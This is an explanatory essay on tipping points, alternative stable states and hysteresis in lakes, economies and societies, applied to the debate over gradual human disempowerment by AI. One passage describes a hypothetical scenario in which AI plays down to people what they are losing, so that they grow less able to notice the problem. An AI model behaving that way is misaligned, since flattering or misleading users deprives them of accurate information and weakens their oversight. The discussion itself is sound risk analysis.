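# Critical transitions and hysteresis in gradual societal change

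## Why slow change can end in an abrupt shift

A critical transition, commonly called "tipping", is a self-reinforcing shift from one stable state to another that begins when a slowly changing pressure crosses a threshold. Ecologists and climate scientists developed the idea to explain why some lakes, reefs and climates change very little for a long time and then change a great deal at once. Sociologists and economists have done related work on neighbourhoods, crowds and markets. These shifts can happen with little visible build-up, and returning the pressure to its old level often doesn't reverse them. Some researchers now suspect that a society could go through a critical transition if it gradually hands its work and decisions to artificial intelligence.

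### A lake that turns turbid

The textbook case is a shallow lake. At first the water is clear and plants grow thickly on the bottom. Nutrients then flow in from farms and sewage, a little more each year, and for a long time the water stays about as clear as before. At some nutrient level the lake quickly turns turbid (cloudy with algae and stirred-up mud), and most of the plants disappear, along with many of the animals. If people then cut nutrients back to a level at which the lake used to be clear, it often stays turbid. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) reports that clear water returns only at nutrient levels substantially lower than those at which the plants collapsed. In Lake Veluwe, in the Netherlands, the stoneworts (bottom-growing algae that resemble plants) collapsed around 1970 as phosphorus rose. Phosphorus then fell gradually, and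 the stoneworts returned only in the 1990s.

The *state* is the condition of the system as measured by one or a few variables, here the clarity of the lake's water. The *driver* is the slowly changing outside pressure that alters the state, here the inflow of nutrients. The lake is odd because the driver changes for years while the state hardly does.

Feedbacks explain why slow change can end in an abrupt shift. A *balancing feedback* counteracts a change. When algae multiply in a clear lake, the water fleas that eat them multiply too and bring their numbers back down. Plants help by hiding the water fleas from fish, taking up nutrients, and holding the mud in place. A *reinforcing feedback* amplifies a change. If the water gets so cloudy that plants start to die for lack of light, fewer plants remain to keep it clear, so it gets cloudier and more plants die. Once the plants are gone, fish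 eat the exposed water fleas and stir up the mud as they search for food on the bottom, and the lake stays cloudy.

Scheffer and colleagues derive two stable states from three assumptions, without an equation. They assume that more nutrients always make the water cloudier, that a lake is always clearer with plants than without them, and that plants die once cloudiness passes a critical value. When nutrients are low, even a lake without plants is clear enough for them to grow back, so the lake ends up clear whatever its past. When nutrients are high, the water is too cloudy for plants to survive even in a lake full of them, and the lake ends up turbid. At levels in between, a lake that has plants is clear enough to keep them, but a lake that has lost them is too cloudy for them to return.

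Within that middle range, a lake with the same inflow of nutrients can be either clear or turbid. These are *alternative stable states*, and which one the lake is in depends on its history, a dependence called *hysteresis*. A clear lake turns turbid when the inflow reaches the top of the range, and it recovers only when the inflow falls to the bottom. Undoing the shift therefore takes a larger reversal of the driver, here nutrient inflow, than the change that caused it. Each end of the range is a *fold*, a value of the driver at which one of the stable states disappears. Not every lake behaves this way. Deeper lakes may respond smoothly to nutrients, with no second stable state.

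Within the middle range, the state the lake settles into depends on where it starts. The starting conditions that lead to clear water make up the *basin of attraction* of the clear state. The usual picture is a ball in a valley, with a hill between it and the next valley. *Resilience* is the size of disturbance the system can absorb and still return to its present state, which corresponds to the width of the valley. As nutrients rise, the valley narrows, but the ball stays near the bottom, so an observer sees little change. Eventually a disturbance that would once have been harmless pushes the ball over the hill into the next valley.

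When a sudden event tips a system that slow change has already weakened, it is hard to say what caused the shift. At Lake Apopka in Florida, a hurricane wiped out the water plants in 1947 and probably triggered the collapse of water quality, but gradual changes in the surrounding farmland had already made the lake vulnerable. Scheffer and colleagues complain that people focus on the storm and overlook the lost resilience. A brief disturbance can also reverse a shift. In whole-lake experiments, a large but temporary cut in the number of fish returned lakes to a lasting clear state, provided the nutrient level was not too high.

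### Where the idea came from

Richard Lewontin raised the possibility of multiple stable states in ecology in 1969. C. S. Holling defined resilience as the size of a stable state's basin of attraction in 1973, and Robert May analysed thresholds in ecosystems with several stable states in 1977. This work was theoretical, and the first experimental examples met strong criticism. Scheffer and colleagues concede that such shifts seemed easier to demonstrate in models than in the world, but in their 2001 review they argued that there was now evidence from lakes, coral reefs, woodlands, deserts and oceans. They also warned that such systems "typically lack early-warning signals". They therefore advised managing the slow drivers, which people can monitor and change, because nobody can predict the events that trigger a shift, such as hurricanes.

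Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues were more hopeful in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). They still held that the state may show little change before the tipping point. But a system near a fold recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down, and they argued that this leaves traces in the system's ordinary fluctuations. If so, different systems might give similar warnings, and their examples ranged from fish populations to epileptic seizures and market crashes. They acknowledged that most of the work so far had used simple models, and that the controlled experiments showing the slowdown involved lasers and neurons.

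The political scientist Morton Grodzins, who studied racial integration in American neighbourhoods, found that most white families stayed while the number of Black families was very small, but that past a certain point the rest left en masse. He borrowed the phrase "tipping point" from physics. Thomas Schelling modelled this process in 1971 and showed that fairly mild preferences can produce sharply segregated neighbourhoods. Mark Granovetter generalised the idea in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person starts a riot, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would riot alone, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

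Granovetter's crowd example shows how a tiny difference can have a huge effect, but not whether that effect lasts. A crowd that riots on Friday may be back at work on Monday. The lake example shows how a change can last, because the lake has a second state that sustains itself after the original push has gone.

### Gradual disempowerment and the dispute over slow harm

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that losses in one of these areas contribute to losses in the others and that the outcome could be effectively irreversible.

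*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes on the hypothesis, argues that people could notice a gradual loss of power and correct it. If an AI system or a small group tries to seize power, the danger may become apparent only when it is too late, and a powerful opponent will resist any correction. A gradual loss gives people time to understand the problem as it unfolds. They could also use capable AI to help solve it, and if everyone were losing out, everyone would have a very strong reason to act. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* concludes that work on the problem can wait.

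The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* uses history to support the same side. It argues that AI will spread over decades, because adoption is limited by how fast people, organisations and institutions can adapt. Electricity took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, largely because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. The essay also argues that institutions learn from crises. The Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, led to new curbs such as circuit breakers. The essay takes slow social harms such as inequality, concentration of power and democratic backsliding seriously, but considers them unlikely to be existential. Its adoption figures are from 2024 and out of date, so the pace it predicts is open to challenge.

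Suppose AI does spread slowly. Nutrients in a shallow lake also build up slowly, and the lake's managers have years to act but no obvious reason to. A slow buildup gives people useful time only if they can see that something is wrong, and if fixing it late is about as hard as fixing it early. Neither is true of the lake. So the dispute is less about how fast AI spreads than about whether society responds to it gradually or abruptly.

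*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* includes a scenario that counts against its own optimism, as part of an attempt to build the strongest version of the hypothesis. In this scenario, people come to prefer AI that plays down what they are losing. They take warnings as attacks on their status, and the minority who still want truthful AI shrinks. People therefore become less able to notice the problem as it gets worse. This differs from a lake, where clouding water does not impair the people who measure it.

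Another objection, raised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), is that the gradual scenarios contain reinforcing feedbacks but no balancing ones, as if people would not respond. Historically, people have provided balancing feedback by resisting new technology. English textile workers broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and writers in the American film and television industry have fought for contractual limits on AI.

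This is a fair objection to the scenarios, but it isn't decisive. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and a clear lake also has plenty of balancing feedbacks until its plants disappear. Jedlička also warns of survivorship bias: societies have often corrected themselves in the past, but that doesn't guarantee they will when the technology is cognitively superior to them. An abrupt shift could also work against disempowerment. Jedlička thinks it quite possible that disempowerment proceeds gradually for a long time until sudden unrest or revolution interrupts it.

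### The argument in five premises

The case against relying on slowness comes down to this:

1. Some social systems have alternative stable states.
2. AI strengthens reinforcing feedbacks that could move those systems from one state to another.
3. Return is harder than departure.
4. Ordinary indicators show little before the shift.
5. No reliable warning arrives in time.

If all five premises hold, the slowness of a change does not guarantee time to correct it. The argument can fail at any one of them, so its length is a reason for some suspicion. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five together only about a 17 per cent chance. The premises aren't independent, because premise 3 follows in part from premise 1, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.

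A sudden social change is weak evidence for the first premise, because a system with a single stable state can also respond very steeply to its driver over a narrow range, then go straight back when the driver is reversed. But the premise only has to hold for some social systems, and one important one would be enough. The second premise could fail even if the first is true. AI's effect might be too weak to matter, or AI might strengthen the balancing feedbacks, for instance by helping people see what is happening and coordinate a response.

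Premise 3 is a matter of degree. Scheffer and colleagues note that the strength of hysteresis varies a lot even among ecosystems of the same kind. The nearest social equivalent is what Jedlička and others call lock-in, where sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate keep a choice in place long after the reasons for it have gone. Railway gauges are the standard example. Britain needed an act of Parliament in 1846 to settle which one to use. Even where premise 3 holds, the fish-removal experiments suggest that a targeted intervention may return a system to its earlier state when easing the driver does not. A society might find such an intervention easier than giving up AI.

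Premise 4 fails if employment, wages or political participation decline visibly and steadily throughout. People could then see the trouble coming without special statistics, as they could with a lake that gets a bit cloudier every summer. Jedlička's counterexample is fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after economies had come to depend on them.

Research on early-warning signals conflicts with premise 5. If critical slowing down produces a measurable signal, the way a system recovers from small shocks could reveal a loss of resilience even while its average condition looks healthy. That would restore much of the optimists' case, provided the signal appears early enough for people to act on it. People have a poor record of foresight without such tools. Jedlička points out that revolutions, coups and wars have often surprised even the people taking part in them.

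## Alternative stable states and hysteresis, worked through in one equation

A single short equation reproduces what the lake does, including the abrupt shift and the difficult return:

dx/dt = p + x − x³

Here x is the state, p is the driver, and dx/dt is the rate at which the state changes. The state rises when dx/dt is positive, falls when it is negative, and stays constant when it is zero. For a lake, a low x could stand for clear water, a high x for turbid water, and p for the inflow of nutrients. The numbers have no units, and zero is the midpoint between the two states, so a negative p means a low inflow.

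The term p pushes the state up or down equally hard at every value of x. The term x is the reinforcing feedback, which pushes the state away from the midpoint, and pushes harder the further away it is. The term −x³ is the balancing feedback, which always pushes the state back towards the midpoint. At x = 0.1, the reinforcing term has size 0.1 and the balancing term only 0.001. At x = 2, their sizes are 2 and 8. The reinforcing feedback is therefore stronger near the midpoint, and the balancing feedback is stronger at the extremes.

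Chow, Morris and Rabbah use this equation to teach the subject in *Hysteresis and Stabillity* (2020). *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (2019) treats a more general version as a minimal model of an ecosystem with alternative stable states. Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk apply it to the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and other parts of the climate system in *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025). None of this shows that the equation describes a society. It is useful because anyone can check each step with a calculator and see which assumptions produce the loop.

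### Equilibria and folds

An equilibrium is a value of x at which dx/dt is zero. When p = 0, this means x − x³ = 0, which factors as x(1 − x)(1 + x) = 0, so the equilibria are −1, 0 and 1.

If a disturbance moves the state from 1 to 1.1, dx/dt is 1.1 − 1.331 = −0.231, so the state falls back. If it moves the state to 0.9, dx/dt is 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, so the state climbs back. The equilibrium at 1 is therefore stable, and by symmetry so is the one at −1. The equilibrium at 0 is unstable, because a state at 0.1 rises at a rate of 0.099, moving further from 0. No real system would stay at an unstable equilibrium for long, but this one marks the border between the two basins of attraction. The state ends up at 1 if it starts above 0 and at −1 if it starts below 0.

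A quicker test for stability uses the slope of p + x − x³ with respect to x, which is 1 − 3x². An equilibrium is stable if the slope there is negative, because small disturbances shrink, and unstable if the slope is positive, because they grow. The slope is zero at x = ±1/√3 (about ±0.577), so any equilibrium between those two values is unstable and any equilibrium outside them is stable. As a stable equilibrium approaches either value, disturbances shrink more and more slowly, which is the source of critical slowing down.

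The equilibria satisfy p = x³ − x. As the driver p rises from 0, the low stable state moves up from x = −1 until it reaches x = −0.577, the end of its stable range. At that point p is (−0.577)³ + 0.577, or 0.385. The low state meets the unstable equilibrium there and both disappear, so p = 0.385 is a fold. The same calculation for the high state gives a second fold at p = −0.385, where x = 0.577. The system has three equilibria between the folds and only one outside them.

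| Driver p | Low stable state | Border (unstable) | High stable state | Upward push that tips the low state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.325 | none | none | no other state to tip into |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.879 | −0.209 | 1.088 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | −0.786 | −0.339 | 1.125 | 0.45 |
| 0.38 | −0.630 | −0.523 | 1.153 | 0.11 |
| 1 | none | none | 1.325 | low state gone |

The last column measures resilience. As p rises from 0 to 0.38, resilience falls from 1 to 0.11, while the low state moves less than a fifth of the way to the high state. This movement speeds up near the fold, and a careful plot would show it. The equation therefore only partly supports premise 4, that ordinary indicators show little before the shift.

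The picture of a ball in a valley is exact for this equation. The height of the ground is x⁴/4 − x²/2 − px, and the state always moves downhill at a speed equal to the steepness. The hill stands 0.25 above the valley at low x when p = 0, but only about 0.025 above it when p = 0.3. For a lake or a society, the valley is only an aid to intuition, because most systems have no exact landscape of this kind, as Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026) point out in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*.

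### Once round the loop

At p = −1, the only equilibrium is −1.325, and the state settles there. p then rises slowly enough for the state to keep up. At p = −0.385 a second stable state appears, but nothing visible happens because the system is still in the basin of the low one. The state passes −1 when p is 0 and reaches −0.577 when p is 0.385. Any further rise in p removes the low stable state, leaving only the equilibrium at about 1.155, and the system climbs to it. Up to the fold, p rose by 1.385 and the state by 0.75. The state then rises by another 1.73 with almost no change in p.

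Lowering p back to 0.38, just under the fold, barely changes the state, which falls from 1.155 to 1.153. At p = 0 the state is 1, although it was −1 at the same p on the way up. The high state lasts until p = −0.385, where x has fallen to 0.577, and then x drops to −1.155. Reversing the shift therefore takes a decrease in p of 0.77, although a tiny increase set it off.

The equation fixes the width of the loop, which can mislead when the equation is applied to a real system. Bdolach and colleagues set p to 0 at the pre-industrial temperature and to 0.385 at the warming that tips each part of the climate. For the Greenland ice sheet, estimates of that warming run from 0.8 to 3 °C. If it is 2 °C, the symmetry of the folds means that the ice sheet, considered on its own, would return only at 2 °C below the pre-industrial temperature. That figure comes from the choice of equation, not from measurement.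 The general version in *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* has extra constants that let a modeller move the states and folds, but those constants have to come from data.

### What the loop requires

Multiplying the reinforcing term by a number k gives dx/dt = p + kx − x³, with slope k − 3x². If k is zero or negative, the slope is never positive, so there is no unstable equilibrium and no fold, and the state retraces its path when the driver reverses. If k is positive, the folds lie at p = ±2(k/3)^1.5. This is ±0.385 for k = 1 and ±0.136 for k = 0.5, so halving the feedback narrows the loop by almost two-thirds. As k shrinks to zero, the two folds meet at a point called a cusp, which *Cusp bifurcation* (Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov, 2007) describes in general form.

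Weakening the feedback is therefore an alternative to easing the driver. For damaged ecosystems, Paige and colleagues advise managers to disrupt the feedbacks that maintain a bad state or strengthen those that support a good one.

The reinforcing feedback also needs a limit. Without the −x³ term, the equation is dx/dt = p + x, which has a single, unstable equilibrium. From any other starting point, x moves towards positive or negative infinity without settling in a second state.

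Scheffer and colleagues give the same condition for a lake in more realistic terms. In their model, nutrients enter from outside, leave at a rate proportional to the amount present, and return to the water through recycling, which increases steeply around a threshold nutrient level. Without recycling there is one equilibrium. Two stable states are possible only if recycling, at its steepest, increases faster with the nutrient level than removal does. A weaker feedback makes the lake respond more sharply than it would without recycling, but leaves it with one stable state. Scheffer and colleagues therefore do not accept a reinforcing feedback alone as proof of alternative stable states.

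The same holds for systems with many variables. The biologist René Thomas conjectured that a system of this kind cannot have two equilibria (barring some degenerate cases) without a reinforcing feedback, and Paige and colleagues credit the first full proof to Soulé in 2003. Such a feedback can arise even between things that harm each other. In the lake, plants reduce cloudiness and cloudiness reduces plants, and the two effects together make a reinforcing loop. But a reinforcing feedback is necessary for a second equilibrium, not sufficient, so evidence that AI strengthens one (premise 2) would not show that a society has a second stable state (premise 1).

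### What hysteresis is not

The physicist James Ewing coined the word "hysteresis" in 1885, from the Greek for lagging behind, after experiments on stretched wires and magnetised iron. According to Morris's *What is Hysteresis?*, Ewing found that the lag hardly depended on how fast he changed the load and did not fade when he held the load constant, so the name misleadingly suggests a delay. Morris defines a hysteretic system as one that has several stable equilibria and moves between them much faster than the driver changes.

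Paige and colleagues explain that an experimenter can demonstrate alternative stable states by starting a system from different points under identical conditions and showing that it settles in different states. To demonstrate hysteresis, the experimenter must also show that the path back differs from the path out. Without that check, several other kinds of change look similar to hysteresis.

Water runs over a dam's spillway once the reservoir reaches the crest and stops when the level falls back to the crest. This threshold is steep but reversible. The equation behaves similarly when k = 0, where x is the cube root of p. Moving the driver from −0.01 to 0.01 then takes the state from −0.215 to 0.215, about 65 times as far as an equal change in the driver near p = 1, but every step reverses exactly. To distinguish such a threshold from hysteresis, one has to lower the driver slowly and see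 whether the state switches back at the same value, because a record in which the driver only rises can't show this.

A slow recovery is harder to rule out, because it also produces a loop. *Lake responses to reduced nutrient loading*, by Jeppesen, Søndergaard and colleagues, compiles 35 cases where people cut the inflow of phosphorus to a lake. Phosphorus stored in the sediment kept leaking into the water, so for the first five to ten years the concentration was typically higher than expected from the new inflow. In most of the lakes it settled at a new level after 10 to 15 years. A graph drawn in year five would show the lake well off its old path, but most of the gap would close with time.

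Chow and colleagues turn this into a test in which the loop must persist as the driver changes ever more slowly. The equation dx/dt = p − x has one stable state. If p cycles smoothly between −1 and 1 every 6.3 units of time, the state differs by 1 between the rising and falling passes through p = 0. The difference shrinks to 0.2 when a cycle takes 63 units and to 0.02 when it takes 630. In the equation with x − x³, the difference approaches 2 as p moves more slowly.

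The stoneworts in Lake Veluwe took more than two decades to return, which is hard to explain by a delay alone. In *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues compared the plants with the phosphorus in the water instead of the phosphorus in the inflow, so the sediment's delay does not affect the comparison. The plants disappeared above 0.20 milligrams per litre and came back only below 0.10. After managers cut the inflow in 1979, phosphorus and algae fell promptly, but the water stayed murky because wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring up the mud. Clear water returned to the whole lake only after fishing had reduced the bream from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

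Lake Veluwe is still an imperfect example. Ibelings and colleagues estimated the plant cover of the 1960s from counts of the birds that ate the plants. They concede that field data alone cannot establish cause, and part of the delay reflects the time the plants needed to build up a stock of seeds and spores. For about ten years the lake was also clear in the shallows and turbid in the deeper parts. Ibelings and colleagues count this as a third stable state, which an equation with two stable states cannot represent.

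Extinction is irreversible in a stricter sense than hysteresis, where some value of the driver still restores the old state. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon, and even ending the hunting did not bring it back, because no pigeons were left to breed. Telling the two apart requires moving the driver back well past the point where the change occurred, to its limit if necessary.

Even that check can mislead. Morris describes a genetic switch made of two genes that repress each other. Adding the chemical IPTG turns the switch on at a concentration of about 40 micromolar. In the equations, the switch turns off again only at a concentration slightly below zero, which is impossible, so it stays on even when all the IPTG is gone. Raising the temperature, however, easily turns it off. Anyone who calls a social change irreversible should therefore say which means of reversal they have in mind.

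A ratchet is a series of steps, each of which is hard to undo separately. If a town builds over one of its fields every year and stops after ten years, it has lost ten fields, and nothing then causes it to lose the rest. A system that has just passed a fold, however, keeps moving even if the driver stops changing. The two can therefore be distinguished by halting the driver partway and seeing whether the system keeps changing. They also reverse differently. The town would have to clear its fields one by one, whereas a hysteretic system goes back all at once when the driver reaches the lower fold.

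The distinction is less clear when each small step has its own loop. Morris describes models that treat a magnetic material as many tiny magnets, each of which flips at its own threshold and flips back at a lower one. Because the thresholds differ, the material as a whole follows a smooth loop with no jump. A population could behave like this if each person took up a technology at one level of benefit and gave it up only at a much lower level. The change would be gradual but still hard to reverse. So premise 3, that return is harder than departure, could hold in a society with no collective tipping point. Premise 4 would then fail, because people could see the change happening.

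Economists call a process path dependent when early accidents decide which of several outcomes it reaches. In 1985 Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard became the standard through accidents in the early history of typewriters, and that it stayed because typists had learned it and manufacturers supplied what typists knew. Other economists dispute that the rival layouts were any better. In 1989 W. Brian Arthur modelled two technologies that each become more attractive as more people adopt them. In his model, the chance order in which early customers arrive can decide which one takes the whole market.

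Path dependence doesn't require a change in the driver. In the equation, with p held at 0, a start at 0.01 leads to 1 and a start at −0.01 leads to −1. Beisner et al. (2003) describe a similar division in ecology, where some researchers study which states a community can reach in a fixed environment and others study what a changing environment does to it. To study path dependence, a researcher compares many cases that began under the same conditions, whereas one case is enough for hysteresis, provided the driver goes up and comes back.

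A system with two stable states can show both hysteresis and path dependence, but path dependence doesn't require two stable states. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each time a ball is drawn, it is returned with another of the same colour. The proportion of red eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The urn also has no driver to reverse.

### A driver that never reverses

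Suppose the driver only rises, as the benefit of using AI might if the systems keep getting better and cheaper. If p climbs from −1 to 1 and stays there, the state jumps when p reaches 0.385 and ends at 1.325. The equation still has a return fold at −0.385, but the fold could be at −0.1 or −10 without changing the outcome, because p never falls back to it. An observer could not tell whether the jump involved hysteresis or just a steep threshold. The definition of hysteresis still applies, since it concerns what the state would do if the driver fell, but the distinction makes no practical difference unless the driver can fall. The upper fold still matters because it determines when the shift comes.

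People can also push the state directly, as lake managers do when they remove fish. *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* (2008) suggests such measures when the phosphorus inflow is well between the two thresholds, and recommends cutting the inflow when it is clearly above the upper one. The equation shows why. At p = 0.3, once a push takes x from 1.125 to just below −0.339, the state stays low by itself. At p = 0.5, the only equilibrium is about 1.19, and the state climbs back to it after any push, however large. If the driver keeps rising past the upper fold, a single push only delays the return to the high state.

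A driver may be reversible even if it has never reversed. Few people expect AI to become less capable, but p stands for the benefit of using it, and a tax, a liability rule or a price rise could reduce that benefit. The width of the loop would then determine how large the reduction must be to reverse the shift. If AI use followed the equation, a tax that brought the benefit back to just below its level at the shift would move the state only from 1.155 to 1.153. People might well conclude that taxes don't affect AI use, when in fact this tax was too small to reverse the shift.

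## Evidence for alternative stable states in ecosystems, economies and societies

A model can be built to have two stable states, so it doesn't prove that a real system has them. To show that, a researcher has to find two lasting states under the same conditions, reached from different starting points. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) concluded that field observations can only hint at such states, and that a good diagnosis also requires experiments and models.

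### What counts as proof

Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, searched the ecological literature for experiments that could determine whether an ecological system has more than one stable state. They accepted four kinds of test and found 35 experiments that used one of them.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Result that shows two stable states | Found / ruled out / inconclusive |
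|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | Raises the driver slowly, then lowers it | The system shifts and returns at different values of the driver | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Non-recovery | Gives the system a large push and leaves it alone | It does not come back | 3 / 5 / 7 |
| Divergence | Starts several copies of the system from different points | The copies settle in different states | 6 / 2 / 5 |
| Random divergence | Treats identical copies identically | Chance sends the copies to different states | 3 / 1 / 1 |

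Schröder and colleagues also count a state as lasting only if it persists until all the individuals that were there at the start have died and others have replaced them. Ten years without change in a forest would be very weak evidence, because most of the same trees may still be standing.

An abrupt jump in a time series doesn't meet any of these tests. The driver may have jumped too, or the system may respond to it steeply but reversibly. The record may also be too short. Ecologists often cited sudden shifts in the northern Pacific as changes of state, but a longer series suggested they were part of a slow, regular cycle.

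Failure to find a second state is also weaker evidence than a sound positive result, because the tests work only at values of the driver where both states exist. At p = 0.5 in the equation, for example, no push would reveal the hysteresis loop.

### Ecosystems

Fourteen of the 35 experiments were inconclusive, mostly because they ended too soon. Of the other 21, 13 found alternative stable states and eight found only one state. Ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments found a second state, compared with three of the nine in the field. One of those three was in Arctic salt marshes, where plants failed to recover after geese had grazed them away. Only one experiment, on baker's yeast, conclusively traced the full hysteresis loop by moving the driver up and back. Two experiments manipulated whole ecosystems, both of them shallow lakes, which are the textbook example of alternative stable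 states. One found no second state and the other was inconclusive.

The gap between laboratory and field results has at least two possible explanations. Laboratory communities are artificial, and constant conditions remove the weather and disturbances that may stop a natural system from settling in any state. Alternatively, second states may be just as common in the field, where good experiments are harder to do. Schröder and colleagues could not decide between these explanations, and they put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a particular system has two states. The same burden seems right for claims about societies, which are at least as variable as a salt marsh and much harder to experiment on.

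Hillebrand et al. (2020) ran a far larger test in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*. They sorted 4,601 measurements from field experiments and observational studies into 36 cases, such as the effect of warming on biomass. Each measurement compared a disturbed site with an undisturbed one. If stronger pressure pushes more and more ecosystems over a threshold, the responses should vary more at some level of pressure, because some ecosystems have tipped and others haven't. The responses should also fall into two clusters.

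The size of the response changed with the pressure in 23 of the 36 cases. Its spread changed significantly in eight, but only three of these looked like thresholds: the effects of land use on mammal numbers, of warming on corals, and of fertiliser on the respiration of microbes. None of the 36 cases showed two clusters.

Hillebrand and colleagues found no clusters, but their test would probably have missed two states in real data even if they were there. When they tried their methods on simulated data with built-in thresholds, the tests worked on clean data, but the test for clusters lost all its power with moderate noise.

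In a reply, Lade et al. (2021) argued that combining different systems can hide the thresholds of each one. Suppose one lake tips at 50 units of phosphorus, another at 80 and another at 120. A graph of many such lakes would slope gently upwards even though each lake changes abruptly. Lade et al. maintained that the evidence from individual cases still stands.

Hillebrand and colleagues (2021) agreed that evidence of thresholds is extensive, but objected that a list of positive cases cannot show how common thresholds are, because studies that look for a threshold and find none are hard to publish. Their own data came mostly from studies with other purposes, which reduces this publication bias. It is still reasonable to believe that some ecosystems have alternative stable states, but not to assume that any given ecosystem does.

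Combining cases is less of a problem when the systems are all of one kind. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) compared nutrient levels with chlorophyll, a measure of the amount of algae, in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. Because a single summer can be unusual, they also averaged each lake's measurements over several years. Averaging should make two clusters stand out more clearly if lakes have two states, or draw the data closer to a single line if they have only one.

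Nutrients explained 84 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll when the data were averaged over five years, compared with 71 per cent for single years in the same lakes. The lakes did not form two clusters at any timescale. This is consistent with sediment records from three lakes, in which Davidson, Sayer and Jeppesen found that decades of progressive change preceded the loss of the plants.

Davidson and colleagues also dispute the evidence from Scheffer and colleagues that temporarily reducing a lake's fish can keep its water clear long afterwards. Drawing on longer records, they say that such lakes typically become turbid again within five to ten years unless people have also reduced the nutrients. This weakens the case for targeted intervention as a cheap substitute for reducing the underlying pressure.

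Davidson and colleagues conclude that the theory of alternative stable states "does not stand the test of time". That conclusion is too strong, because only 99 of the 902 lakes had enough data for a five-year average, and only 27 of those remained when the analysis was narrowed to intermediate nutrient levels, where two states are most likely. They checked their method on simulated lakes, but in the main simulation the two states were very far apart. At one milligram of nitrogen per litre, one state had about 40 micrograms of chlorophyll and the other 170, so the method might miss a smaller gap.

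Total phosphorus is also a problematic driver because it includes the phosphorus inside the algae, so algae and phosphorus will rise together to some extent whatever the lake's dynamics. Schröder and colleagues require a driver that the system does not affect, and nutrient inflow would come closer to meeting that requirement. In addition, the strongest evidence from Lake Veluwe concerned plants, which chlorophyll in the water doesn't measure.

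Even so, the study seriously weakens the standard account. If lakes usually had two widely separated states, a sample this large should have shown some sign of them. Davidson and colleagues accept that the reinforcing feedbacks exist, and that fish and plants can take 10 to 15 years to respond to a change in nutrients. Even a lake with only one stable state might therefore improve little in the decade after managers cut the nutrient inflow.

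### Economies

Economists borrowed the word "hysteresis" and gave it a looser meaning. British unemployment peaked at 3.3 per cent between 1945 and 1970, but by the mid-1980s it was above 12 per cent and showed little sign of falling. Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, proposed that wages depend on bargaining between firms and "insiders", the people who already have jobs, and that the unemployed have no say in it.

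Suppose a firm has 100 workers and lays off ten of them in a slump. The remaining 90, the insiders, then bargain for the highest wage at which the firm will keep them all. If demand recovers as everyone expects, wages rise and the ten stay unemployed. Employment grows only if demand rises unexpectedly after the insiders have fixed the wage, and the people hired then become insiders too. *Hysteresis in Unemployment* (1986), by Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers, discusses this theory alongside another about how long people have been out of work.

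In the purest version of the insider model, any level of employment sustains itself, whether 60 workers, 90 or 95. Employment behaves like a ball on a flat table, which stays where a push leaves it until an equal push in the other direction moves it back. There are no separate valleys, so there is no fold and no abrupt shift. Blanchard and Summers acknowledged this difference and used "hysteresis" for any very strong dependence on the past, including a very slow return. British unemployment eventually fell below 5 per cent in the 2000s. That rules out a permanent trap, but governments had by then changed the rules for unions and benefits, so it doesn't show what the economy would have done by itself.

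Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) describes a loop much more like the lake's. A firm must pay to enter a market and cannot recover the money if it leaves. Because the price of its product changes unpredictably, the firm waits until the price is well above its costs before entering, in case it falls again. After entering, the firm tolerates losses for a while, because if it left and the price recovered, it would have to pay to enter again.

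In Dixit's main example, running the firm costs 1 a year, entering costs 4, the interest rate is 2.5 per cent and the price typically moves by about 10 per cent a year. If the firm were sure the price would not change, it would enter above 1.10 and leave below 1. Because the price is uncertain, it enters at 1.47 and leaves at 0.77, so the gap between the two thresholds is seven times as wide. At a price of 1.2, a firm stays where it is, whether in the market or out of it.

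That gives two lasting states under the same conditions and makes it difficult to return to the first. But this result comes from a model of a single firm. Firms with different costs have different thresholds, so a whole industry could move round a smooth loop, like the magnetic material made of many tiny magnets. The effect also lasts only as long as the investment, because a firm whose equipment has worn out must decide again whether to enter. A company that has paid to reorganise its work around AI would face a similar calculation, so it might be slow to go back even if no other company influenced it.

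The best data on lasting economic damage come from local job losses. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American areas whose factories competed with Chinese imports. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), they found that the surge in competition had levelled off by 2010, yet the share of people with jobs in the most exposed areas was still depressed in 2019. This can't establish hysteresis, because the competition hadn't gone away, and employment would also stay depressed under continued pressure in a system with only one stable state.

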